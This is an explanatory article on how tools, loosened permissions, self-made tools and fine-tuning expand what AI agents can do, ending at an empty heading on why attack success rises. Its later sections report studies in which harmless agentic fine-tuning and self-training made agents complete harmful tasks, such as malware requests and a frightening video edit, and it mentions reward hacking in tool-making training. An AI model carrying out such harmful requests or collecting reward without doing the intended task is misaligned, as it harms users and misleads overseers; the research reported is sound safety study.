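# Expanding what an AI agent can do: fine-tuning, looser constraints and self-made tools

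## What is an agent's action space, and what can expand it?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is such a model run in a loop. At each step, the model chooses an action, software called the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. A tool is a function or program that the agent can call by name with arguments, and a tool call is one such request, for example "open the file cells.tif". The harness presents the available tools to the model. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take at a given step. An agent whose only tools are a calculator and a web search cannot send an email, even if its model can write one.

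In their survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote that tools can expand an agent's action space. Models can also make their own tools, they wrote, by generating programs or combining existing tools into stronger ones, and they speculated that agents might one day become self-sufficient in making tools. In the same year, the LATM framework ("Large Language Models as Tool Makers") tried this idea, using one model to write tools and another to use them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the step from tool user to tool creator its own section in their survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*.

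### The loop in words and in symbols

Suppose a biologist gives an agent a microscope image and asks it to count the cells and save a file with each cell outlined, so she can check the count. At first the harness provides three tools: `open_image` shows the image to the model, `threshold` turns every pixel above a chosen brightness white and the rest black, and `count_regions` returns the number of separate white patches.

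The usual formal description of such a situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the chooser never sees the whole state of the world. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *DynaSaur*, a paper on agents that write their own actions, use a version with these parts, together with a set of tasks:

| Part | Symbol | In the cell-counting task |
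|---|---|---|
| States | s ∈ S | Everything true of the machine: files on disk, pixel values, running programs |
| Actions | a ∈ A | Calls to the three tools, and the final answer |
| Transitions | T(s, a), a probability distribution over next states | After `threshold`, a black-and-white copy of the picture sits in memory |
| Observations | o ∈ O, drawn from the distribution Z(s, a) | A picture, a number or an error message |

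The model chooses its next action from the history hₜ, which holds the task, the earlier actions and their results. It never receives s. It picks action aₜ with probability πθ(aₜ | hₜ), where θ stands for the model's weights. Xu and colleagues write a tool action as a pair (d, u), where d is the tool and u its arguments, and add one special action that ends the run with an answer. Thresholding at brightness 120 is therefore a different action from thresholding at 121, so even three tools give a large action space.

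The harness turns the model's text into actions. In *DORA Explorer* (2026), a method for getting models to explore more varied actions, a parser ψ converts the model's text yₜ into an action, aₜ = ψ(yₜ). Text that yields no feasible action counts as invalid. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on more than 300 tools, sorts failures more finely. Some calls have the right form but fail when the software runs them, such as a query for a user who does not exist. Others are malformed, with an invented tool name or arguments that do not fit.

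An agent's observed behaviour comes from the model and the harness together. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) expresses the overall policy as a function of a model policy and a "scaffold" policy, where the scaffold is the part of the harness that handles prompts, memory and the routing of calls. It treats tools as part of the environment. This division is useful here because it separates training, which changes the model, from adding a tool, which changes the environment the model acts in.

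### What holds the agent back

Many of the cells in the image touch, and `count_regions` counts two touching cells as one. The agent may now fail for quite different reasons.

An agent may fail because its model chooses badly. For example, the model may not try a higher threshold that would separate some of the touching cells, or it may pass the brightness as a word when the tool needs a number. In both cases, the right action is in the action space A, but the model's policy πθ gives it too little probability. Fine-tuning addresses this problem by further training an already trained model on examples or by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

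In other cases, the tool does not exist. None of the three tools can split a white patch in two or write a file. The model might still look at the picture and answer "214" correctly by luck, but it cannot save a file of outlines without a tool that writes files. Somebody has to supply another tool, or the agent has to write one, which is tool creation.

A rule can also stop an agent from using a tool it already has. A permission is a rule in the harness or the operating system that determines whether an action goes ahead. It is often combined with a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives typical defaults: no network access, a sandbox that usually confines the agent to the current workspace, and a policy on when it must stop and ask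 a person. Loosening constraints means changing such rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* page lists three ready-made profiles, the broadest of which is called `danger-full-access`.

An agent takes an action only when the model selects it, the necessary tool exists, and the rules allow it. Removing one of these limits has no effect while another still applies. For example, giving an agent network access changes nothing if the model never tries to download anything.

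### New outcomes, and old ones at a lower price

Now the harness adds a shell, a program that runs typed commands, including commands that run Python programs. For the biologist, the agent can now write a program that splits touching cells along the lines where they meet, and it can save the outlines. The shell greatly enlarges R(A), the set of end states that some sequence of actions from A can produce.

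The agent still has no network access, so it cannot download a model that other biologists trained to find cells and stored in an online repository, a shared folder for a software project's code and the history of its changes. Writing a cleverer program does not help because, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex applies its network destination rules to scripts and to any subprocess that a command starts. The operator can expand R(A) again by setting `network_access = true` in a configuration file. The agent can then download the repository, but the same permission also lets it send the biologist's unpublished images to a stranger's server. Operators can limit network access to a list of approved domains.

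Next the agent writes a tool. It puts its sixty lines of Python into a function, `count_cells`, and checks the function with a unit test, a small program that runs one piece of code on an input with a known answer and compares the result (here, a drawn image with exactly twelve discs). The function goes into the agent's tool library, the stored collection from which it can retrieve tools later. What can the agent reach now that it could not reach before? In principle, nothing. Wherever a sequence of actions contains a call to `count_cells`, the agent could have run the sixty lines in its place, so

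R(A ∪ {count_cells}) = R(A).

The equation holds only because the agent already had the shell. A second agent with just the three original tools would gain a new outcome from `count_cells`, because it could now save outlines. Whether a self-made tool extends an agent's reach therefore depends on what the agent could already run and on the permissions around the tool. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent generates can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. As long as the sandbox enforces its limits, a tool the agent writes can't reach anything the shell couldn't.

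The tool changes how much a task costs and how reliably the agent completes it. Suppose a task takes sixty correct choices, and the model makes each correctly 95% of the time and cannot repair a mistake. It then finishes about 5% of its runs. If a tool cuts the sixty choices to three, it finishes about 86%. Real agents notice and fix some of their errors, so the true gap is smaller, but they still finish more often with the tool.

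The best measurement of this effect comes from *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 language models on NetHack, a long, difficult dungeon game, with different sets of actions. One set contained the game's primitive commands, such as a single step or a kick. Another contained 78 skills, Python procedures like `explore` and `fight_melee` that issue only those commands. In principle, the skills allow nothing that the commands don't. Yet with skills, average progress, on a scale derived from human games, rose from 0.69% to 1.98%. The cost of a game fell by 86%, from $4.35 to $0.59, because the software called the model about a fifth as often. On the hardest task in MiniHack, a set of smaller tests in the same game world, GPT-5 won none of its 32 attempts with primitive commands and a quarter of its attempts with skills.

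People wrote the skills, so the experiment measures how much a good library helps but doesn't test whether an agent could write one. The 1.98% figure is also very low, and no model came close to finishing the game.

Cupiał and colleagues formally define a skill using the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced to reinforcement learning in 1999. An option has a set of situations in which it may start, a rule for choosing primitive actions while it runs and a rule for when to stop. The NetHack skills can start anywhere, and they stop when the job is done or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. `count_cells` can also be described as an option, since it may start on any image and stops when it has saved the outlines or hit an error.

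Tools can also shrink an action space if they replace lower-level commands. In one game, a vault guard demanded that the player drop his gold, but the library had no skill for dropping gold. GPT-5 had both skills and primitives in that run. After several useless calls, it used primitive commands to drop the gold and walk out, which an agent with only skills could not have done. Across the 14 models, however, agents with both sets made 95% as much progress as skills-only agents, at 2.3 times the cost. An operator who replaces the cell-counting agent's shell with `count_cells` likewise makes the agent cheaper to run but limits what it can do.

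Adding a tool does not always reduce the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that an agent uses. *GenericAgent* (2026), which describes an agent with a deliberately small set of general tools, explains that each additional tool lengthens the prompt and makes it harder to choose the right one. In ComplexMCP, the descriptions of all the tools come to about 30,000 tokens, and an average run sends them to the model twelve times. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of web agents, found that enabling tools generally increased token use. The tools that one system's model had written saved steps on some tasks but were too complex and specialised to use reliably on others.

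### In principle and within a budget

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give definitions that make "in principle" more exact. A model's support is the set of outputs it produces with probability above zero. Its empirical support includes only the outputs with probability at least ε, a chosen threshold. Its feasible support under a budget B is the set of strategies it can carry out, in at least one way, within B tokens.

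Lin and Xu then prove that a tool enlarges the empirical support. Suppose a problem's answer is a string of m random bits that only a black box can supply. A model that can call the box gets the string, while a model without it has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is negligible for 256 bits. Because this probability is not zero, the proof covers only the empirical support, although their summary says that the plain support grows. A language model normally gives every possible next token some tiny probability, so the plain support already includes almost any text. It does exclude actions that need a blocked network connection, because no text the model writes can get through.

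The budget argument is more practical. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas a model that checks them one by one in prose needs tokens in proportion to how many there are. For any token budget, some problem is too large to solve in prose but small enough to solve with code. Lin and Xu compare prose with code, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that already has Python. If the biologist's images arrive one a day and each session starts from an empty history, the agent must write and debug its sixty lines again each day, and under a tight budget it will sometimes run out of tokens before it has a count. With `count_cells` in the library, the same job takes one call. The biologist then gets results she did not get before, even though R(A) has not changed.

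### What training changes

Fine-tuning leaves the tools and the rules alone and alters πθ. Does that let an agent solve anything new, or does it only make the agent steadier? Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, draw the line as follows. Training brings capability expansion if the trained agent can solve some problem that the original model would never solve, however many attempts it had. It brings an efficiency improvement if both can solve the problem and the trained agent succeeds more often on a single attempt. To tell the two apart they run an agent n times on a problem, with at most T rounds of interaction each time, count the c successes, and estimate the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds:

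PASS@(k, T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it approaches a yes or no: can the agent solve the problem at all?

Zhai and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on 200 questions with a single search tool. They tested the original and trained models on 100 questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds, with 64 runs per question and up to five rounds in each. The original model solved 77 questions at least once and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. Zhai and colleagues take this as a real expansion of what the model can do, but the evidence is weak. On a control set of 100 mathematics problems without the search tool, the trained model gained three and lost three, so changes of that size occurred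 even where the training had no net effect. Failure in 64 runs also doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a problem. If it finds a solution once in a thousand attempts, 64 runs will miss it about 94% of the time.

Their own explanation fits the more modest reading. Training shifted probability towards strategies the original model already had, and the gain came more from how the agent used what it found than from what it searched for. Similarly, Lin and Xu cite a theorem that reinforcement learning on checkable answers cannot give positive probability to an output that started with zero probability. But for a user, an action that goes from one run in a million to one in ten is effectively new.

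Suppose that before training, the cell-counting agent's model calls `count_cells` on one image in twenty and estimates the rest by eye, and that after training it calls the tool on eighteen in twenty. Training doesn't change the shell, the network rule, the library or R(A), but the biologist now gets a file of outlines on most days.

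## How does fine-tuning teach a model new actions?

To make an agent call `count_cells` more often, a trainer needs a way to tell good calls from bad ones. The trainer can collect good calls and train the model to imitate them, or let the model try things and reward the runs that succeed. Some researchers have also changed the model's output layer so that the model no longer has to write out an action as text.

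### Imitating recorded calls

In imitation, the model trains on text that contains correct tool calls and learns to predict the calls along with the words around them. Writing these examples by hand is slow. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, write its own. They showed it a few examples for each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. GPT-J then inserted calls into a large collection of ordinary text, and software ran each call and recorded the result.

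Many of these calls were useless, so Schick and colleagues kept only those that made the text after them easier to predict. They measured this with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A lower loss means a better prediction. For each call they computed two numbers:

- L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result.
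- L⁻ is the loss when it doesn't see the result. They computed this once with the bare call and once with no call at all, and took the smaller value.

The call is kept if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. L⁻ and L⁺ are calculated over only the next five tokens, with weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

Suppose a text reads "The 50 images held 10,700 cells, or 214 per image", and the model inserts a calculator call, 10700 / 50, just before "214". Treat "214" as one token. The model gives it a probability of 0.01 with no call, 0.02 with the bare call and 0.80 with the call and its result. If the other words are equally likely in all three cases, they cancel out, and

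L⁻ − L⁺ = 5/15 × (ln 0.80 − ln 0.02) ≈ 1.23.

The call passes at a threshold of 1.0 and fails at 2.0. If the model had inserted it three tokens earlier, the weight on "214" would be 2/15 and the score 0.49. The filter therefore tends to keep calls made just before the text that uses their answer.

The method is also wasteful. More than a million documents gave only 3,680 calculator examples at a threshold of 0.5, and 138 at 2.0. Some bad calls also got through. A search for "Fast train success", inserted into an advertisement, scored 0.92 although it returned an article about a 1971 pop single.

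Even so, training on the filtered text worked. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-J's score rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, while GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. With its tools disabled, the trained model scored 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. But the model still called tools too rarely. When it always wrote its most probable next token, it called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in the WebQuestions set. Schick and colleagues therefore made it start a call whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most probable. It then called a tool on every question, and its accuracy rose from 19.3% to 26.3%.

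This filter suits tools that look things up. A call that saves a file returns something like "saved", which hardly helps predict the next sentence, so the filter would probably discard the call. Toolformer also sampled each call independently, so its training text never showed one tool's output being used as another tool's input.

Later work records whole runs instead. *LAM SIMULATOR* (Hoang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from question templates such as "In the past [TIME_PERIOD], find the agent with the ...". For each template, the researchers wrote a sequence of tool calls that computes the right answer. A language model filled in the blanks, and an agent tried to answer the question with tools that could differ from those in the hidden solution. The researchers kept a run only if its final answer matched the computed one and the agent had corrected any tool error in its very next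 action. The model then trained on its own successful runs, including the corrected mistakes. Checking the final answer makes it possible to reward long chains of calls that Toolformer's filter could not assess.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good calls, only a way to score what the agent did. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

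Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R).

Training raises the probability of actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions in attempts with a negative one. Suppose the cell-counting agent makes eight attempts at one image, with a reward of 1 for a correct count and 0 for a wrong one, and two attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If both successful attempts called `count_cells`, that call becomes more likely, as does every other action in those attempts, including any that did nothing useful.

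If all eight attempts fail, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. This is called the exploration problem, and it is worst for new actions. A model that calls a tool in one run out of a thousand has a 0.8% chance of calling it at least once in eight attempts. According to *Agent0* (2025), a paper on agents that generate their own training data, reinforcement learning for tool use is also notoriously unstable over many turns if the model hasn't first been trained on supervised examples.

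One remedy is to choose tasks that the model solves about half the time. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model write such tasks. They started with two copies of the same small model, a generator and a solver. The generator writes a user's request, a list of tools and the tool call it proposes as the correct answer. The solver sees the request and the list and must produce that call. The solver tries each task eight times, and the number of successes measures the task's difficulty. The generator gets the full difficulty reward of 1 if two to six attempts succeed, 0.58 for one or seven, and 0.11 for eight. It gets nothing if every attempt fails, because the task is then probably ambiguous or impossible.

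The solver's reward gives partial credit of 0.2 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.5 for the right values, with a deduction for unnecessary calls. A solver that gets the tool and argument names right but every value wrong still earns half the reward, so it gets some training signal before its first fully correct call.

After three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five tool-calling benchmarks rose from 24.9% to about 47.3%. Acikgoz and colleagues report 47.84%, but their five scores average slightly less. Training the same model on existing collections of 4,000 to 210,000 examples gave scores between 43.6% and 46.1%. The self-written tasks therefore beat the best of these collections by about one point, though even matching it is striking. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less than five points.

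No tool runs in this training. The solver earns a reward for matching the generator's call, so it learns the generator's errors too. Acikgoz and colleagues keep only tasks on which the solver's repeated answers agree with the generator's, but both started as the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. The generator earns no difficulty reward for a task the solver never solves, which keeps the training close to what the solver can already do. This fits the evidence from Zhai and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability towards strategies the model already had.

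A trainer can also reward a model for making tools. *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, a Python interpreter, a Wikipedia search and a tool called `create_and_execute_mcp`. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to agents. To use this tool, the model supplies a name, a description, Python code and a first set of inputs for a new tool, which the software creates and runs immediately. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1. The model also earns smaller rewards for a usable plan, a new tool in the required format and a tool call that runs successfully.

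These intermediate rewards help training credit individual steps instead of a whole run at once. SEARL also groups steps from different attempts that used the same tool, and gives each step a second advantage relative to its group. If two attempts call a `quadratic_solver` and only one then gets the right answer, training can favour the way that attempt used the tool. After each round, SEARL stores only the tools from the highest-scoring attempt at each task and merges tools with similar descriptions.

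SEARL's results were mixed. On AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems, SEARL solved ten and GRPO four, but ARPO, a method that trains no tool library, also solved ten. GRPO did better than SEARL on easier mathematics, scoring 88.7% to SEARL's 86.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 73.6% to 68.2% on MATH500. SEARL's clearest lead was on Bamboogle, whose questions combine facts from several sources. It scored 30.4% there, compared with 24.8% for the next-best method.

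Feng and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools were trivial and that the reward might encourage reward hacking, where the model collects reward without doing what the trainer wanted. For example, a function that adds two numbers has the right format and runs without error, so it can earn both tool rewards even if it isn't needed. Since the agent already had Python, the new tools could only make solutions more efficient or more reliable, and on easy problems they seem to have added more work than they saved.

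### Actions outside the vocabulary

In all these methods the model still writes its calls as text, and a parser turns the text into actions. Another method is to add new outputs to the model itself. The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Each row produces a score, and the scores become the probabilities of the next token. Adding a row adds a possible output, which does not have to be a word.

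*ToolkenGPT* (2023) gave each tool its own token, a "toolken". Training used demonstrations to set one vector per tool and left the rest of the model frozen. The model could then select a tool the same way it selects a word. This took less computation than fine-tuning the whole model, and it let the model use more tools than a prompt has room to describe.

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from choosing a tool to operating it. The model starts in ordinary language and can at any point choose a routing action, such as "calculate", which hands control to an external environment. The software then restricts the model to that environment's actions, which for the calculator are its buttons. To find the average number of cells, the model would press 1, 0, 7, 0, 0, ÷, 5, 0 and =. The = button returns the result as text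 and takes the model back to language.

This restriction prevents some errors that a parser would have to handle. Inside the calculator, the model cannot invent a tool name or write a malformed call, although it can still press the wrong digits. The new actions also need no new input tokens, because the software describes each one in the history in plain text.

A new row of random weights would make the new action a blind guess. Yue and colleagues instead copy the row for the word that describes it, so that at first the model is about as likely to enter the calculator as to write "calculate". They then train it by reinforcement learning with what they call counterfactual rollouts:

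1. The model attempts a problem in the normal way.
2. The software finds places in that attempt where the word "calculate" would have been likely, such as after "To solve it, first". It picks one and forces the model to enter the calculator there.
3. The model continues from that point to a second answer.
4. If none of the normal attempts at the problem earned a positive reward, training uses the forced attempts, and the advantage of each is its reward minus that of the original attempt. Otherwise, training uses the normal attempts, as in GRPO.

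This directly addresses the exploration problem, since the model is exposed to the new action's effects even if it would almost never have chosen that action. Yue and colleagues call the whole method EARL.

They tested it on four kinds of calculator problem. Arithmetic mixes numbers written as digits and as words. Countdown asks for an equation that combines four given numbers into a target, so the model has to adjust its plan after each result. GSM8K* is GSM8K with much larger numbers, and Count asks how often a digit occurs in a number. The comparison methods used text calls. One imitated labelled examples and then trained with GRPO, another got instructions in the prompt and trained with GRPO, and a third got the same instructions and trained with counterfactual rollouts. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o for comparison:

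| Method | Arithmetic | Countdown | Count | GSM8K* | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 41.3 | 18.9 | 66.9 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 22.6 | 11.8 | 74.1 | 24.0 | 33.1 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 56.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| Prompt and GRPO | 80.3 | 60.7 | 98.6 | 33.3 | 68.2 |
| Prompt and counterfactual rollouts | 64.9 | 55.2 | 94.6 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
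| EARL | 78.1 | 84.3 | 98.7 | 53.7 | 78.7 |

The new actions and the new training method helped on different problems. On GSM8K*, counterfactual rollouts with ordinary text calls came within 1.4 points of EARL, so the new actions added little. On Countdown, the new actions mattered most. When Yue and colleagues trained models on Countdown alone, replacing text calls with the new actions raised the score from 58.2% to 75.1% under GRPO, and adding counterfactual rollouts raised it to 80.1%. The 26.3% improvement they report on Countdown is a relative gain, equal to 17.6 points (from 66.7% to 84.3%).

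In a second test, the model had to sort hidden numbers using only "compare" and "swap" actions. EARL sorted four items perfectly with the fewest possible swaps, 1.92 on average. It averaged 5.71 comparisons, more than both insertion sort, a textbook method (4.92), and the optimum (4.67). Yue and colleagues then lowered this to 4.83 by removing redundant steps from the learned algorithm. They describe the algorithm as competitive with classical designs, but for comparisons this is true only after the redundant steps are removed.

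All these environments have only a few possible actions. A web search takes free text and a shell takes whole programs, so for many tools the model would have to go back to writing language. The method also requires adding rows to the model's output layer, which someone who rents a model through a company's interface usually can't do.

### Does the training carry over to new tools?

*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning to use one tool, such as a calculator, teaches small open models to use tools in general. For each request, the model received up to five similar tools and had to pick the right one and fill in its arguments, or answer directly if none was suitable. Some of the tools and requests had appeared in training and others had not.

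Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes made models worse at using tools. Mistral-7B picked the right tool 45.3% of the time when it had only the tools' descriptions, but 18.3% of the time after fine-tuning on examples from a set of 800 single-tool requests. Its calls were in the correct format 99% of the time, so it had learned to write well-formed calls, but mostly to the wrong tools. The other three models got better at picking tools, though Llama-3.1-8B got worse at naming the arguments.

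He and colleagues then built training examples in contrasting pairs. In one kind of pair, the same request appears first with no suitable tool and then with one. In the other, it appears first with a weak tool, such as a restaurant search that omits the cuisine, and then with both the weak tool and a better one. The model also had to rank the available tools before calling one. With this training, Mistral-7B picked the right tool 80.3% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 90.2%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o with descriptions alone.

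These figures make the transfer look better than it was. GenTool outperformed models trained on only one example from each pair by 18% to 34% on requests that had appeared in training with other tools on offer, but by about 3% on new requests, whether or not the tool was new. GPT-4o had also written many of the test tools by the same process as the training tools, and nobody ran the calls. He and colleagues conclude that existing models rely heavily on memorising tools.

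Their 800 starting examples may also have been too narrow. In the Tool-R0 experiments, training on existing collections with thousands of examples almost doubled a small model's average score on five separate benchmarks. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a model needs to train on many kinds of tool to handle new ones.

Hoang and colleagues also held out some tools and tasks. For CRMArena, a benchmark of customer-service work, their agents explored with 15 of the 25 tools and trained on four of the six kinds of task. They report that training each model on its own runs improved GPT-4o by 24.1% and GPT-4o-mini by 49.3% on this benchmark. On ToolBench, a broad collection of public web tools, GPT-4o improved by 4.1%. These figures do not separate held-out tasks from familiar ones, so they are stronger evidence that a model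 can learn from its own successes than that the learning transfers to new tasks.

### When to train and when to describe

The alternative to fine-tuning is to describe the tool in the prompt. The description takes effect at once, and an operator can correct it by editing a sentence. Training takes longer. GenTool's training took up to 15 hours on four data-centre graphics processors, and one pass of SEARL's took about ten hours. If the cell-counting agent writes a new version of `count_cells` every week, retraining the model each time makes little sense.

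For today's large models, it is usually better to start with a description than with fine-tuning. This is partly a guess, because most of the experiments above trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest model in them was GPT-4o, from 2024. But GPT-4o, given only descriptions, picked tools better than any of He and colleagues' small models did after ordinary fine-tuning, and newer models have had more training in tool use. GPT-4o's small gain on ToolBench and larger gain on CRMArena also suggest that a strong model has less to learn about tools in general than about a particular company's tasks.

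Fine-tuning makes more sense when the tools rarely change and the agent uses them very often. In ComplexMCP, for example, the model received long tool descriptions repeatedly in every run, and training might reduce that repetition. Fine-tuning is also useful when a small model has to run on local hardware, or when the difficulty lies in how to use the tool. In Countdown, a description can explain what each calculator button does, but it won't teach the model which sum to try after a bad result. The trainer also needs a reliable check on success and some tools held back for testing, since GenTool's Mistral model would have looked fine if only the format of its calls had been checked. Further training can also change a model's weights in ways that weaken its refusals of harmful requests, whereas a description in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

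The biologist has only one tool and a few images a day, so a good description of `count_cells` is probably enough. A hospital has a much better reason to train a small model if it wants to process thousands of images a day on its own computers.

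## Does fine-tuning for action weaken a model's refusals?

Developers usually train a chat model to decline some requests, such as writing malware. Suppose the biologist's lab fine-tunes such a model on a thousand recordings of an agent counting cells. The recordings contain nothing harmful but also no refusals, and the fine-tuned model may decline harmful requests less often than before. Evaluators can measure this with the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful tasks that it completes. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can also attempt a harmful task and fail.

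*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) summarises earlier work on chat models, in which training on ordinary instruction data made Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo refuse far fewer harmful prompts. Refusals dropped sharply in the first five training steps.

### Harmless web and coding data

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, looked for the same effect in agents. They fine-tuned three small open models on harmless recordings of agents, with one set showing web browsing and another showing problem-solving by writing and running Python. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on the coding set.

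For ordinary web skills they used 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, such as searching a forum or planning a route. For harmful web tasks they built their own test, WebDojo, with seven mock websites that include a shop and a mail service. Its harmful tasks are short, four steps at most, and one asks the agent to buy cocaine at the shop. The coding agents' ordinary tasks were household chores in a text-only world (MINT-ALFWorld). Their harmful tasks came from RedCode-Exec, where a user might ask the agent to delete the file that holds a computer's user accounts. These are the percentages before and after fine-tuning:

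| Model and training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
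| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Attack success rose in all eight cases. On web tasks, Llama's ordinary success rate rose by 20 points and its attack success rate by 38, while its refusal rate fell by 24. Gemini's figures changed in much the same way.

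Attack success rates support Hahm and colleagues' description of the loss of safety as consistent across models, but refusal rates do not. After training, GLM refused three of 63 harmful web tasks, up from two, and Qwen refused eight, also up from two. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate barely changed.

Most of the refusal rates were also low to begin with. The web prompt may be partly responsible, since it includes the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand". The prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the changes on its own, but the same models might refuse more under a neutral prompt.

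### Models that train themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that generate their own training tasks. In one training method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternately invents and solves coding problems, and software checks the solutions by running them. The researchers compared four Absolute-Zero models with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models they started from.

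On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. It also fell on two other collections, SALAD-Bench and HEx-PHI. The worst result was on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malware. Of the two models that started from a coding model, the smaller refused 50 of these requests before self-training and one after. The larger refused 52 before and eight after.

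RedCode-Gen is also the best evidence here that refusals disappeared, because only clear refusals count, not useless code. HEx-PHI is weaker evidence. Its judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe. A 5 means the answer does exactly what the user asked, so a model that gets better at following instructions can get a lower safety score without refusing any less.

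Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps to see how the decline unfolds. The safe rate fell gradually over the whole run, whereas the earlier work on chat models found a sudden drop.

The self-written problems were ordinary coding tasks with no harmful content. Shao and colleagues also collected the correct solutions from the self-training and trained the original 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate them. The model's safe rate on HarmBench was 70.5% before either kind of training, 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 52.25% after imitation. This is a single comparison on one model, but it suggests that imitation, the simpler method, may reduce safety more than reinforcement learning does.

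Two other self-trained systems were full agents. AgentGen trains Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on planning tasks in environments invented by a language model. After this training, the model handled a smaller share of cases safely on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases with tools. SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents, and the share in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training.

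In one of these cases, a user wanted a horrific picture inserted into a normal video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, while the self-trained one opened an image editor and started the task. It also became worse at avoiding phishing websites, with unsafe completions rising from 18% to 71%. But SEAgent had become far better at using software in general. Its success rate on tasks in one word processor, for example, rose from 4% to 32%, so some of the unsafe completions probably reflect greater skill.

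### Harmful training data

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports a much larger effect, but from training on harmful data. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it general questions about unrelated pictures, and another model scored how harmful its answers were from 0 to 100. The average score for the worst of three answers to each question rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On text-only questions, it reached 41.2.

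Despite the title, this experiment tested answers to questions, not an agent's actions. It shows that a model trained to give harmful answers on one subject also gives them on others, even when nobody asks for harm. Hahm and colleagues trained their agents only on harmless examples, but the agents carried out harmful requests. A lab that checks its training data for racist or criminal content can avoid the first problem and still end up with an agent that carries out harmful requests.

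### Why attack success rises

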